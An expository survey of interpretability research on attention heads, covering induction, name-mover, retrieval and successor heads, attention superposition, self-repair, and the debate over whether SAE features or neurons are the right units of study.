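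An induction score measures the first property. In the sequence "cup moss nine cup moss nine", for example, the score uses the attention weight from each token in the second half to the position that induction predicts. The weights in this table are invented.

| Position and token | Predicted target | Head's attention on the target | Equal attention on all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, "cup" | 2, "moss" | 0.80 | 0.25 |
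| 5, "moss" | 3, "nine" | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 6, "nine" | 4, "cup" | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Average (the score) | | 0.70 | 0.21 |

A head that attended only to the previous token would score 0, as would one that attended only to the earlier copy of the same token. The score of a head that spread its attention equally would also fall towards 0 as sequences got longer.

A high prefix-matching score doesn't establish that a head copies. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. This head helped with translation. While the model wrote a sentence in one language, the head attended to the matching place in an earlier version of it in another language. The team suspected that later layers had to process the head's output further.

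### What the 2022 evidence established

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most *in-context learning*, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a short period early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed no such rise and formed no induction heads.

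Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix a position's key with the key from the position before it, which makes a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then improved at in-context learning too, and deeper models did so earlier in training. Ablation provided the most direct evidence. When the team removed the induction heads from small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning disappeared.

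"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its largest models and rates the evidence there as correlational. It does describe heads in a large model that meet the strict definition of an induction head and also do something more abstract. One attended to earlier lines with the same pattern, so from "January bird" it attended to "April fish" rather than "grey bird". About 65 percent of its attention went to the correct positions. These examples make it plausible that induction heads account for most in-context learning in a large model, but a few selected heads can't establish it.

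### Twenty-six heads for one kind of sentence

The standard example of naming heads by role is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It uses the same task that Makelov and colleagues used to test SAE features, in which GPT-2 Small has to continue a text such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads and sorted them into seven classes.

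| Class | Attends from | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | First "John" | Copies information about "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Sends the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | Last word | Second "John" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
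| Name mover | Last word | "Mary" | Copies the name into the prediction |
| Negative name mover | Last word | "Mary" | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Last word | Varies | Replaces the name movers if someone removes them |

The team worked backwards from the output with a technique called *path patching*. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output with the same head's output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The replacement affected only the path from that head to a chosen destination, such as the output or another head's queries. They first found the three name movers this way, and then the four S-inhibition heads that influence them.

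Each label needed further evidence. The attention pattern partly supported the "name mover" label, since these heads put an average of 59 percent of their attention on the correct name. The researchers then passed names through each head's output-value matrices. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. So these heads copy names in general, not only in the sentences used to find them.

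The induction heads matter on this task because their output carries the position of the repeated name. By the usual definition they should copy the token they attend to, but here that token is "went", which is useless as an answer. Changing the position information in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads did at least 88 percent as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position did less than 8 percent as much. A head can therefore pass the standard test for induction and still have a different function on another task.

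Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it. The remaining heads preserved 87 percent of the difference in score between "Mary" and "John". But a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads preserved about as much, so this test can't establish whether the circuit is complete.

Backup heads can make ablation misleading. Removing all three name movers reduced the score difference by only 5 percent because backup heads took over their function. For a stricter test, the team removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The two agreed closely for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But a search for the worst case found sets where they differed by 3.09, compared with the model's original score difference of 3.56, so the circuit was still missing some of the mechanism.

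The circuit did lead to a useful prediction. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When a sentence about Mary was added, GPT-2 Small gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23 percent of the time, compared with only 0.4 percent when the extra mention was of John. The team admits that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

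Researchers still use the task to try out new methods, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because they can compare their results with the published circuit. That fame is awkward for testing AI agents that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which Claude names several of the head classes and cites the original paper. An agent that reports the same classes may be remembering them. (Claude's response also gets the task backwards, giving the repeated name as the right answer.)

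### Heads for categories of words

Naming 26 heads took many separate experiments. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) automated the search for heads that promote a given category of words. They recorded each head's outputs on many prompts and tried to rebuild them from the directions in the model's output matrix for words such as "France" and "Japan". The better these directions accounted for the outputs, the higher the head ranked for the category "countries". A related search over the whole vocabulary found a head in Mistral-7B whose top words were "British", "American" and "European", and another whose top words were the names of months.

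The team then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs. Reversing eight heads, or 0.8 percent of Mistral's total, made the model noticeably worse at trivia questions whose answer was a country. It lost less accuracy on other questions, and reversing random heads from the same layers made no significant difference. When the team used a simpler ranking, based on the average score a head gave to country names, reversing the top heads affected all questions equally.

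The same approach worked on image captions. Reversing 16 heads in the vision-language model LLaVA removed almost all colour words, so "a pink sweater" became "a sweater". Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by 5 raised the number of colour words by more than 60 percent. Both sets of captions stayed reasonably accurate.

The random controls are strong evidence that these heads affect the chosen words, but it is less clear that the heads represent the category. The method defines a concept by a list of words and mostly tests whether those words appear, so a head that promotes colour words would pass even if it had no information about the colours in the picture. Reversing a head's sign is also a stronger intervention than ablation, because it subtracts the head's contribution twice. This pushes the model away from the words and can exaggerate how much the model normally depends on the head.

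Categories can also affect where a head attends. Some heads act as filters: given a list of items and a question about fruit, they attend to the fruits. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for the part of the query and key vectors responsible for this. For each category they compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{item in the category}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{item outside it}\,].$$

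Each matrix $q k^\top$ contains the products of the query's entries with the entries of one item's key. The subtraction cancels anything that all the items share and leaves the part of the match that depends on the category. A standard decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions involved.

In Llama 3.1 8B, one direction in query space and one in key space were enough to capture each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles. Swapping the coordinates of a fruit and an animal along these directions moved much of the attention from one to the other. Swapping coordinates along random directions moved far less. Some attention stayed where it was, so the heads also use information the method didn't capture.

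A second experiment distinguished two possible explanations for the same attention pattern. The prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with a question about where the jam is. A head that attends to the right box could find it by matching "jam" or by tracking that the jam came second in the list. Lee and colleagues found one set of directions for the object and another for its order. Swapping either set moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

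With this method, researchers must choose the categories beforehand, so they can confirm that a head distinguishes fruits from animals but can't discover a category that nobody has thought of.

### Heads that retrieve an answer

To answer a question about a long document, a model has to find the relevant passage. Wenhao Wu and others searched for the heads that do this by hiding a short fact, the "needle", in a long text. They counted a head as a *retrieval head* if the token it attended to most was in the needle and was also the token the model wrote next.

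This works when the answer is a literal copy. Suppose instead that the needle places Yuki near the Eiffel Tower and the question asks who has been to France. A head could attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", and the copying test would miss it. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore score heads by their contribution to the answer, the quantity $\varphi$ defined earlier. With $n$ tokens in the needle and $N$ in the whole text, the score is

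$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \varphi_{ij} \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \varphi_{ij},$$

averaged over the correct answers. The second term removes contributions that don't depend on the needle. For a 10-token needle in a text of 1,010 tokens, a head that contributes 1.3 from the needle and 2 from everything else scores $1.3 - 0.02 = 1.28$. If a head promotes "Yuki" equally from every position, the terms cancel and it scores 0.

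The team tested the scores on questions that share few words with the needle. For Qwen3-8B, the overlap between the model's answers and the right ones was 0.401 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mean-ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced it to 0.000. Ablating the 50 heads that ranked highest on the copying test reduced it only to 0.292, and ablating random heads made little difference.

This test risks being circular, because removing heads that raise the right answer's score will naturally make that answer less likely. To check this, Gema and colleagues ablated other heads that also contributed strongly to the answer, but mostly from outside the needle, and found almost no harm. Ablating the retrieval heads left arithmetic and the recall of well-known facts near their normal level, so the damage wasn't general.

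Another control kept the contrast between the needle and other text but used only attention weights. It was less effective on three of the six models, about equal on two, and better on Gemma 3 27B when the team removed 20 or 50 heads. Measuring what a head writes therefore makes the search more reliable, but attention weights contain much of the same information when researchers compare the right positions.

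The label "non-literal retrieval head" is also a little too narrow. In five of the six models, ablating these heads harmed literal copying as well. Ranking heads by activation patching instead produced a top ten that shared only two heads with the original for Qwen3-8B, and three for Gemma 3 12B. The evidence supports a claim about the heads as a group better than it supports a label for each one.

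### Heads on ordinary text

Most of these labels come from a narrow set of prompts, such as sentences about two people or a fact hidden in a long document. Anthropic's tool HeadVis is designed to show what a head does across ordinary text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used it to study heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They warn that a head's behaviour on broad text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

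HeadVis shows the passages where a head attends most strongly, much as a feature's page shows the passages that activate it. It also explains individual attention scores in terms of features like those from an SAE. If features with activations $f_a$ and directions $d_a$ are active at position $i$, and features with activations $g_b$ and directions $d_b$ at position $j$, the score before scaling is approximately

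$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\; d_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_b.$$

Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features. In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest term paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break. It works like an ordinary induction head, except that it matches a sound instead of a token. An induction score would not detect this match because it counts only exact repetitions.

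Earlier work had identified another of the heads as the one that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. The passages where it attended most strongly included dialogues and lists of labeled examples, but no multiple-choice questions. In each case the head seemed to copy whatever the model had marked as relevant, and selecting a multiple-choice answer is a special case of this. A third head, known for measuring the width of lines, also had two unrelated functions.

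Luger and colleagues still couldn't describe the answer-selection head precisely enough to test the description. With a more precise description, they could have used a language model to check it against every example, as researchers do with feature labels.

In their last case, one head often attended between the names of places and people. To test whether it links things that belong together, the team wrote 185 controlled prompts of the form "*these five cities* are all cities in *this country*", with one city from somewhere else. In 98 percent of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own, so that explanation was wrong. This is because, in the query-key space defined by the head's matrices, a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and was unrelated to those of other cities.

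On ordinary text, this pattern was much harder to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had moved information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. As with "was" and "waste", the attended word had little to do with what the head was reading, this time in a current transformer. Even allowing for information moved between positions, many of the head's other examples didn't clearly fit the pattern, and some weren't about places at all.

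## Whether a single attention head is a meaningful unit

A name such as "induction head" implies that the head has one job and does that job alone. Either assumption can be wrong. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses both problems under the term *attention superposition*, by analogy with the superposition of features. An attention layer may perform more distinct operations than it has heads, and the paper calls each of these operations an *attention unit*. One head would then take part in several operations, and a single operation could depend on several heads.

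### Several jobs in one head

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads that map an item in an ordered list to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "1" to "2". They tested eight kinds of list, including days, months and letters. For each item, they passed the token's vector through the first MLP and then through a head's output-value part, and checked whether the next item scored higher than every other item in the list. They called a head a *successor head* if it passed this test for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2.

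The evidence for the label "successor head" is unusually good. An SAE trained on one such head's inputs had features for the last digit of a token's position in its list, so the same feature was active on "2", "32", "second" and "February". A probe trained only on numerals predicted this digit correctly for 94 of 102 tokens from the other lists. The label is accurate but incomplete, because successor heads also complete acronyms, copy tokens and promote numbers larger than a number already in the text.

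Most heads don't have even one clear function. He et al. cite an inspection of every head in GPT-2 Small that left more than 90 percent of them uninterpreted. If a head has several functions, ablating it removes all of them. Kadem and Zheng conclude that ablation can then show that the head is important but not which function it serves.

One way to separate the functions is to split the head's query-key matrix with a singular value decomposition:

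$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_i \lambda_i\, q_i k_i^\top.$$

Before scaling, the attention score from a position with vector $x$ to one with vector $y$ is then a sum of terms $\lambda_i (q_i \cdot x)(k_i \cdot y)$. Each term is large only if $x$ has a large component along $q_i$ and $y$ has one along $k_i$, so each pair of directions may perform a separate function.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, had a language model label the top three singular vector pairs of every head in Llama 3.2 1B. In one head, the first pair responded to phrases like "from [place]" and to abbreviations such as "NY", while the second linked words about festivals to the names of holidays and months. Setting the second pair's singular value to zero weakened the head's attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween".

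The labels for the holiday pair had F1 scores of 0.96 and 1.00, compared with 0.14 for guessing. Many other directions scored zero. The team does not treat high scores as evidence that the directions are meaningful, because features of random networks can also get them. The ablation is better evidence, though it comes from selected examples.

A head's singular vectors might not match the features it uses, since singular vectors are always at right angles to each other and features need not be. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a toy model in which they could observe both. The head's singular vectors turned towards the features that determined its attention, and those features moved to right angles with the others. The true features of real models are unknown, so the team tested whether a few singular vectors account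 for most of a head's attention to a given token, as they should if singular vectors and features align. For heads in Pythia-160M's circuit for the "Mary and John" task, one to four of the 64 singular vectors were typically enough. The pattern disappeared when the team rotated the singular vectors at random, so it doesn't come merely from a few large singular values.

### One job across several heads

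Studying attention heads one at a time can miss what they do together. Suppose one head divides its attention equally between the previous token and the token two places back, and a second head attends only to the token two places back. If both heads write the same information, the first with strength 2 and the second with strength −1, their combined weight is 1 on the previous token and 0 on the other. Later layers then receive the information from the previous token alone.

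Researchers at Anthropic built a toy case in 2024 in which two heads carried out five known attention units. To look for the same thing in a language model with 18 layers, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained *multitoken transcoders*. A multitoken transcoder imitates one layer in three steps:

1. An encoder computes feature activations at every position, much as an SAE does.
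2. Each feature has a *head loading vector*, with one number for each head in the layer. These numbers combine the heads' attention patterns into a single pattern for that feature, which moves its activations to other positions. In the example above, the loading vector would be (2, −1).
3. A decoder adds the feature's direction at the destination.

The team then restricted each feature to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to match the original error, and its features more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues say these results moderately increased their belief in attention superposition, but ask readers to treat them like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. That caution seems right, because a restricted model would probably fit somewhat worse even if every unit had its own head.

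Some units may also span layers. An SAE trained jointly on the value vectors of two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. But the transcoder's induction features relied mainly on heads that the team had already identified as induction heads, so the label "induction head" had some basis.

### Low-rank sparse attention

Multitoken transcoders reuse the original attention patterns. The replacement designed by He and colleagues, called low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa, learns new ones. It receives the same input as an attention layer and learns to predict the layer's output with thousands of very small heads. At position $i$, small head $h$ computes a single number,

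$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j),$$

where $w_v^h$ is the direction it reads from each position. It then writes $z_i^h$ along one output direction. Only the small heads with the largest values at that position contribute to the output. For each layer of Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 original ones, and 64 are active per token.

Because $z_i^h$ is one number per token, researchers can collect the passages where it is highest and use them to label the small head, as they would an SAE feature. In 24 comparisons between Lorsa heads and SAE features, the labels predicted behaviour better for the Lorsa heads in six, worse in three and about equally well in 15.

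Many of the units are narrower versions of known heads. One performs induction only for the word "you" and draws almost equally on two of the original induction heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, three units read the first number in "36 + 62 =". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4 to 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6 to 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

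He et al. give two figures for how many units span several heads. In the main text, they put the share at about a quarter. In an appendix, they count how many original heads it takes to account for 90 percent of each unit, and find that roughly half of the units in Pythia-160M come mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. By either figure, about half or more of the units belong mostly to a single head.

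Lorsa heads are also less independent than the name "head" suggests. In Pythia, groups of 64 share the same query and key weights, because giving each head its own low-dimensional weights made the predictions much worse. Most Lorsa heads are inactive. The method can't find a unit that spans two layers.

### Why a head attends where it does

A multitoken transcoder can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the attention went there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by writing each attention score as a sum over pairs of SAE features. HeadVis later used the same decomposition.

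They combine it with a measure of what each head contributes to a feature circuit. Take a source feature with activation $f_s$ and direction $d_s$, and a target feature in the next layer, at the same or a later position, with activation $f_t$ and direction $d_t$. Head $h$ contributes

$$f_s f_t\,\bigl(d_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\bigr)\,A^h_{ts}$$

to the connection between them. This *head loading* is large only if the head attends from the target's position to the source's and its output-value part turns the first direction into something like the second.

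Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and breaks off at the next "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and they found that the heads responsible attended to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. The completion looks like ordinary induction, which the standard account explains by a head finding "Sally" because the token before it was "Aunt". When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model suggested common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

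This experiment involved roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, so no single head does the job alone. A single attention score can also combine several matches. For example, when the aunt is called Mary Sue, features for "Mary" match features for "the token after Mary", and features for aunts' and uncles' names separately match each other. Kamath and colleagues label a head only by its role on the prompt they are studying and generally expect it to have other roles on other prompts.

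The decomposition explains an attention score, but not the final attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the competing tokens. Researchers still have to look through those scores by hand to find out why the head did not attend to another token.

### Testing the induction label

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, by which they meant predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Many other researchers use the term to mean learning a task from examples in the prompt, such as ten words each followed by its capitalised form.

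Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. They identify function vector heads in three steps:

1. Average a head's output over many prompts that each contain ten correct examples of a task.
2. Shuffle the answers in those examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrate the task.
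3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompts with the average from the first step, and measure how much this helps the model produce the right answer.

One study of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters compared the top 2 percent of heads by induction score with the top 2 percent by function vector score. In seven models, no head was on both lists, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the typical function vector head had a higher induction score than about 90 to 95 percent of all heads.

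This correlation can confound an ablation study. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on tasks learned from examples fell more than it did after random ablation. But when they left the top function vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still greatly reduced accuracy.

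On the measure used by Olsson and colleagues, the order was reversed in models with at least 345 million parameters, where induction heads mattered more. So the 2022 result isn't simply wrong, but it doesn't extend to larger models learning a task from examples.

A head's function can also change during training. In checkpoints of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had first been induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

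They offer two explanations. Induction may help a head learn a more effective mechanism, which then replaces it. Or the head may keep both functions and have a lower induction score because its attention now serves several purposes. They favour the first explanation, partly because function vector heads with low induction scores still matter a great deal. That argument doesn't rule out the second explanation for the heads that changed. Testing whether those heads still perform induction on ordinary text would be more direct.

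### Stronger induction without better learning

Another way to test the induction label is to encourage induction during training. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on text mixed with short sequences of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself. They used the same amount of compute to train these models as models trained only on natural text.

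In the two smaller sizes, strong induction heads appeared in earlier layers than they otherwise would have. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed at any size. On simple tasks learned from examples, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did clearly better than the others. It also formed clearer induction heads than the models of that size trained with copies, even though the copies were meant to strengthen the induction-head signature.

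The table shows how accuracy on those simple tasks changed after ablation.

| Model and training text | Top induction heads removed | Same number of random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, natural text only | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5 billion, with copied sequences | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion, natural text only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1 billion, with copied sequences | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that a model doesn't necessarily depend on a visible mechanism, and suggest that the copied sequences produced redundant induction heads. But the copies displaced natural text, and the models trained on them predicted ordinary text worse, which may explain some of the difference in performance.

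Sabry and Belz chose heads by induction score alone, so some of the heads they removed may also have been function vector heads. This could explain why the losses in the middle column seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's result.

### Four kinds of evidence for a head's role

A researcher can move a function vector into a new prompt, and the model will perform the task there. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) asked whether heads identified by ablation also pass this demanding test. The study used three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of task, including arithmetic, comparisons and dates. The table shows the results for adding and subtracting clock times in Qwen 2.5 7B.

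| Evidence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove five selected heads | The right answer's log-probability fell by 1.88 nats, compared with at most 0.49 on other tasks |
| Decodability | Predict the kind of task from the selected heads' outputs | 77 to 91 percent correct across the kinds of task |
| Repair | Restore the leading head's own activation at the prompt's tokens | This undid 82 percent of the damage |
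| Transfer | Move the leading head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt | The addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21 nats, but the control rose by 1.34 |

The first three results would normally support a claim that the head represents the requested operation. In the control for the fourth, the source prompt asked for the *same* operation as the target, so there was no change of operation to transfer. The control had an even larger effect, so the activation must have carried something broader about the source prompt.

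None of the heads that Quirke tested transferred an operation cleanly. The full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, and a failed transfer could also mean that the method isn't sensitive enough. To check its sensitivity, Quirke added a known function vector to prompts that left the task open, and success rose from 27 to 80 percent. But the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, and the tests on heads required overriding such a request. The negative results are therefore a reason not to infer transfer from the other three kinds of evidence, but they are weaker evidence that these heads contain no reusable operation.

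### When other heads compensate

It is hard to measure whether a head is necessary, because other heads can compensate when it is removed, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small do for the name movers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between whole attention layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple way to estimate the size of this compensation. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for about 0.3.

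Heads can compensate for the removal of other heads in two ways. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces both in the "Mary and John" task. When the name movers are removed, backup heads, which copy the names they attend to, attend more to the right name, and negative heads, which lower the score of the names they attend to, attend less to it.

The word "backup" suggests a part that waits until another part fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the compensation is present all along. Ordinary ablation removes a component and compares two states, so it can't distinguish a part that switches on from one that responds in proportion to its input. They instead varied the strength of a component's signal, $\lambda$, and measured how much a later component $r$ supported the right answer:

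$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it is reversed. Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 0.2 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.5. The later component then contributes −0.3 in the normal model and +0.2 when the signal is absent. A researcher running an ablation study would describe the component as compensating for the missing signal, although it follows the same rule in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a *counterweight*.

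The test used true-or-false questions in four chat models. Of 81 later components, mostly individual neurons or directions within a layer, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the results at strengths between them fairly well. In the "Mary and John" circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights, which makes "backup" a doubtful name for them. The other three didn't fit, so some heads may switch on, and another smooth curve might describe the responses equally well.

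Whichever account is right, a small ablation effect doesn't mean the head has a small role in the intact model. Researchers can reduce the problem by holding other components fixed during an intervention. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues needed to change fewer than half as many heads once they froze the attention patterns of the rest.

### The case for heads

Some tasks depend mostly on one head. He et al. measured how much each of Pythia-160M's 144 heads contributed to induction. One scored 4.00, and the next highest scored 0.89. In Quirke's study, a single head in Qwen accounted for most of the damage to arithmetic performance, although it seemed to support producing answers in general rather than arithmetic specifically. Successor heads recur in models of very different sizes, which suggests that the division into heads is relevant to what models learn.

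Heads also have the advantage over learned dictionaries of being part of the network, so they are the same for everyone who studies a given model, whereas two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn mostly different features. Lorsa and multitoken transcoders are learned dictionaries too, so their units need the same checks as SAE features, against random networks and across repeated training runs.

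The boundaries between heads also constrain what the model can compute. Everything a head moves from one position to another shares the same attention weight, however many functions the head has. This can explain some mistakes. For example, in the small transformers that Elhage and colleagues studied, a head that raised the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also raised the probability of "keep … in bay". A tidier description, with a separate unit for each correct phrase, would give no reason to expect this error.

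## Features, neurons or curved surfaces: which unit to study

A tidy description in terms of SAE features can mislead, because a feature can have an accurate label and a predictable effect on the output without being one of the variables the network computes with. Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations.

### A giraffe feature in a model without giraffes

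Bushnaq imagines a model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers for attributes such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use only these numbers to work out which shapes to draw, so they have no variable for "giraffe". If a researcher set the fifty numbers to match a unicorn, the later layers would draw one, even if the training data contained no unicorns.

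Suppose the researcher now trains an SAE on the later layers. Representing a picture can take fifty active features if each feature stands for one variable, but only one if each stands for a kind of animal. The sparsity penalty therefore favours "giraffe" and "elephant" over "furriness" and "size", and a wider SAE might add "fat giraffe". The same pressure can produce a feature for blue squares in a model that represents colour and shape separately.

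The "giraffe" feature would pass most of the usual tests. It would activate on requests for giraffes and little else. Clamping it to a high value would push the fifty numbers towards those of a giraffe, and the model would draw something like a giraffe.

Unusual combinations of features would show the difference. If giraffes have a size of 5 and elephants a size of 6, activating both features at full strength gives a size of 11, so the model should draw one enormous animal. A researcher who thought the two features were the model's own variables would more naturally expect a picture of both animals.

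Defenders of SAEs reply that a language model, unlike this drawing program, has a huge number of tasks and works on only a few at a time. Furriness doesn't matter while the model is completing a Latin sentence. Even if drawing an animal uses every animal variable at once, those variables are inactive on most text, so they are still sparse. An SAE also has a limited number of features to cover everything the model does, and using fifty shared features for animals instead of a thousand separate ones leaves more for other subjects.

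That argument is good for narrow SAEs but weakens as SAEs get wider. Templeton and colleagues' widest SAE, for example, had enough capacity to learn eleven San Francisco features.

### The strong feature hypothesis

The giraffe example is a problem for the *strong feature hypothesis*. This is the view that everything the network computes with is a direction (the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis) and that a person can understand each direction by itself. If both claims were true, a long enough list of labelled features would describe the whole model. Some researchers have suggested making a model safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous.

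Few researchers would defend the hypothesis in this form, but people can assume it without noticing, for instance by treating the number of interpretable features as a measure of how much of a model they understand. One reason to doubt it is that a network could have internal variables that correspond to nothing in its input or output, like the counter in a program that repeats a step ten times. The passages that activate such a variable might have nothing obvious in common.

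Some knowledge may have no corresponding feature. A chess program that searches many moves ahead may choose one move over another because the positions that follow it are better on average. The program stores its choice, but the reason for the choice is the whole search. If a language model pursued a goal in a similar way, a list of its features might contain nothing that corresponds to the goal.

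Under the linear part of the hypothesis, adding more of a direction should strengthen a concept, and adding two directions should combine two concepts. Hewitt (2026) tested this on common language models in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. A single steering vector made a model do four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered well for one task but whose sum steered for an unrelated third.

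Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so they might have little to do with the directions a model uses on ordinary text. Hewitt expects this objection and asks for a definition of a "natural" direction that SAE features would meet. The request is fair, especially since researchers often steer with SAE features at strengths the model never reaches by itself. Still, the experiments are better evidence about steering than about ordinary computation. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear and objects only to relying on linearity in general.

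Features can be useful even if the network doesn't compute with them. Suppose a model sorts pictures of red and blue eggs and cubes, using one variable for colour and one for shape. An SAE might instead find four features, one for each combination of colour and shape. These divide the pictures into four cases, much as a software tester divides a program's inputs into groups that the program should treat alike. If the model behaves consistently within each case, a tester can check four cases instead of every picture. But a purple egg fits none of the four cases, even though the model's own variables would handle it easily.

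### Cammarata's case for neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued for going back to neurons, which are part of the network and need no second model to find them. In most current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers,

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h),$$

where $h$ is the input from the residual stream and $g$ and $u$ are learned weights. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, with $w$ a fixed vector. SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values near zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If $g \cdot h$ is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when $u \cdot h$ is 2 and about −5.7 when it is −2. If $g \cdot h$ is −3, the activation is no larger than about 0.3 in either direction. A neuron can therefore have two meanings, one for each sign, and researchers call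 these its two poles.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published three years earlier, the median neuron scored 0 for interpretability.

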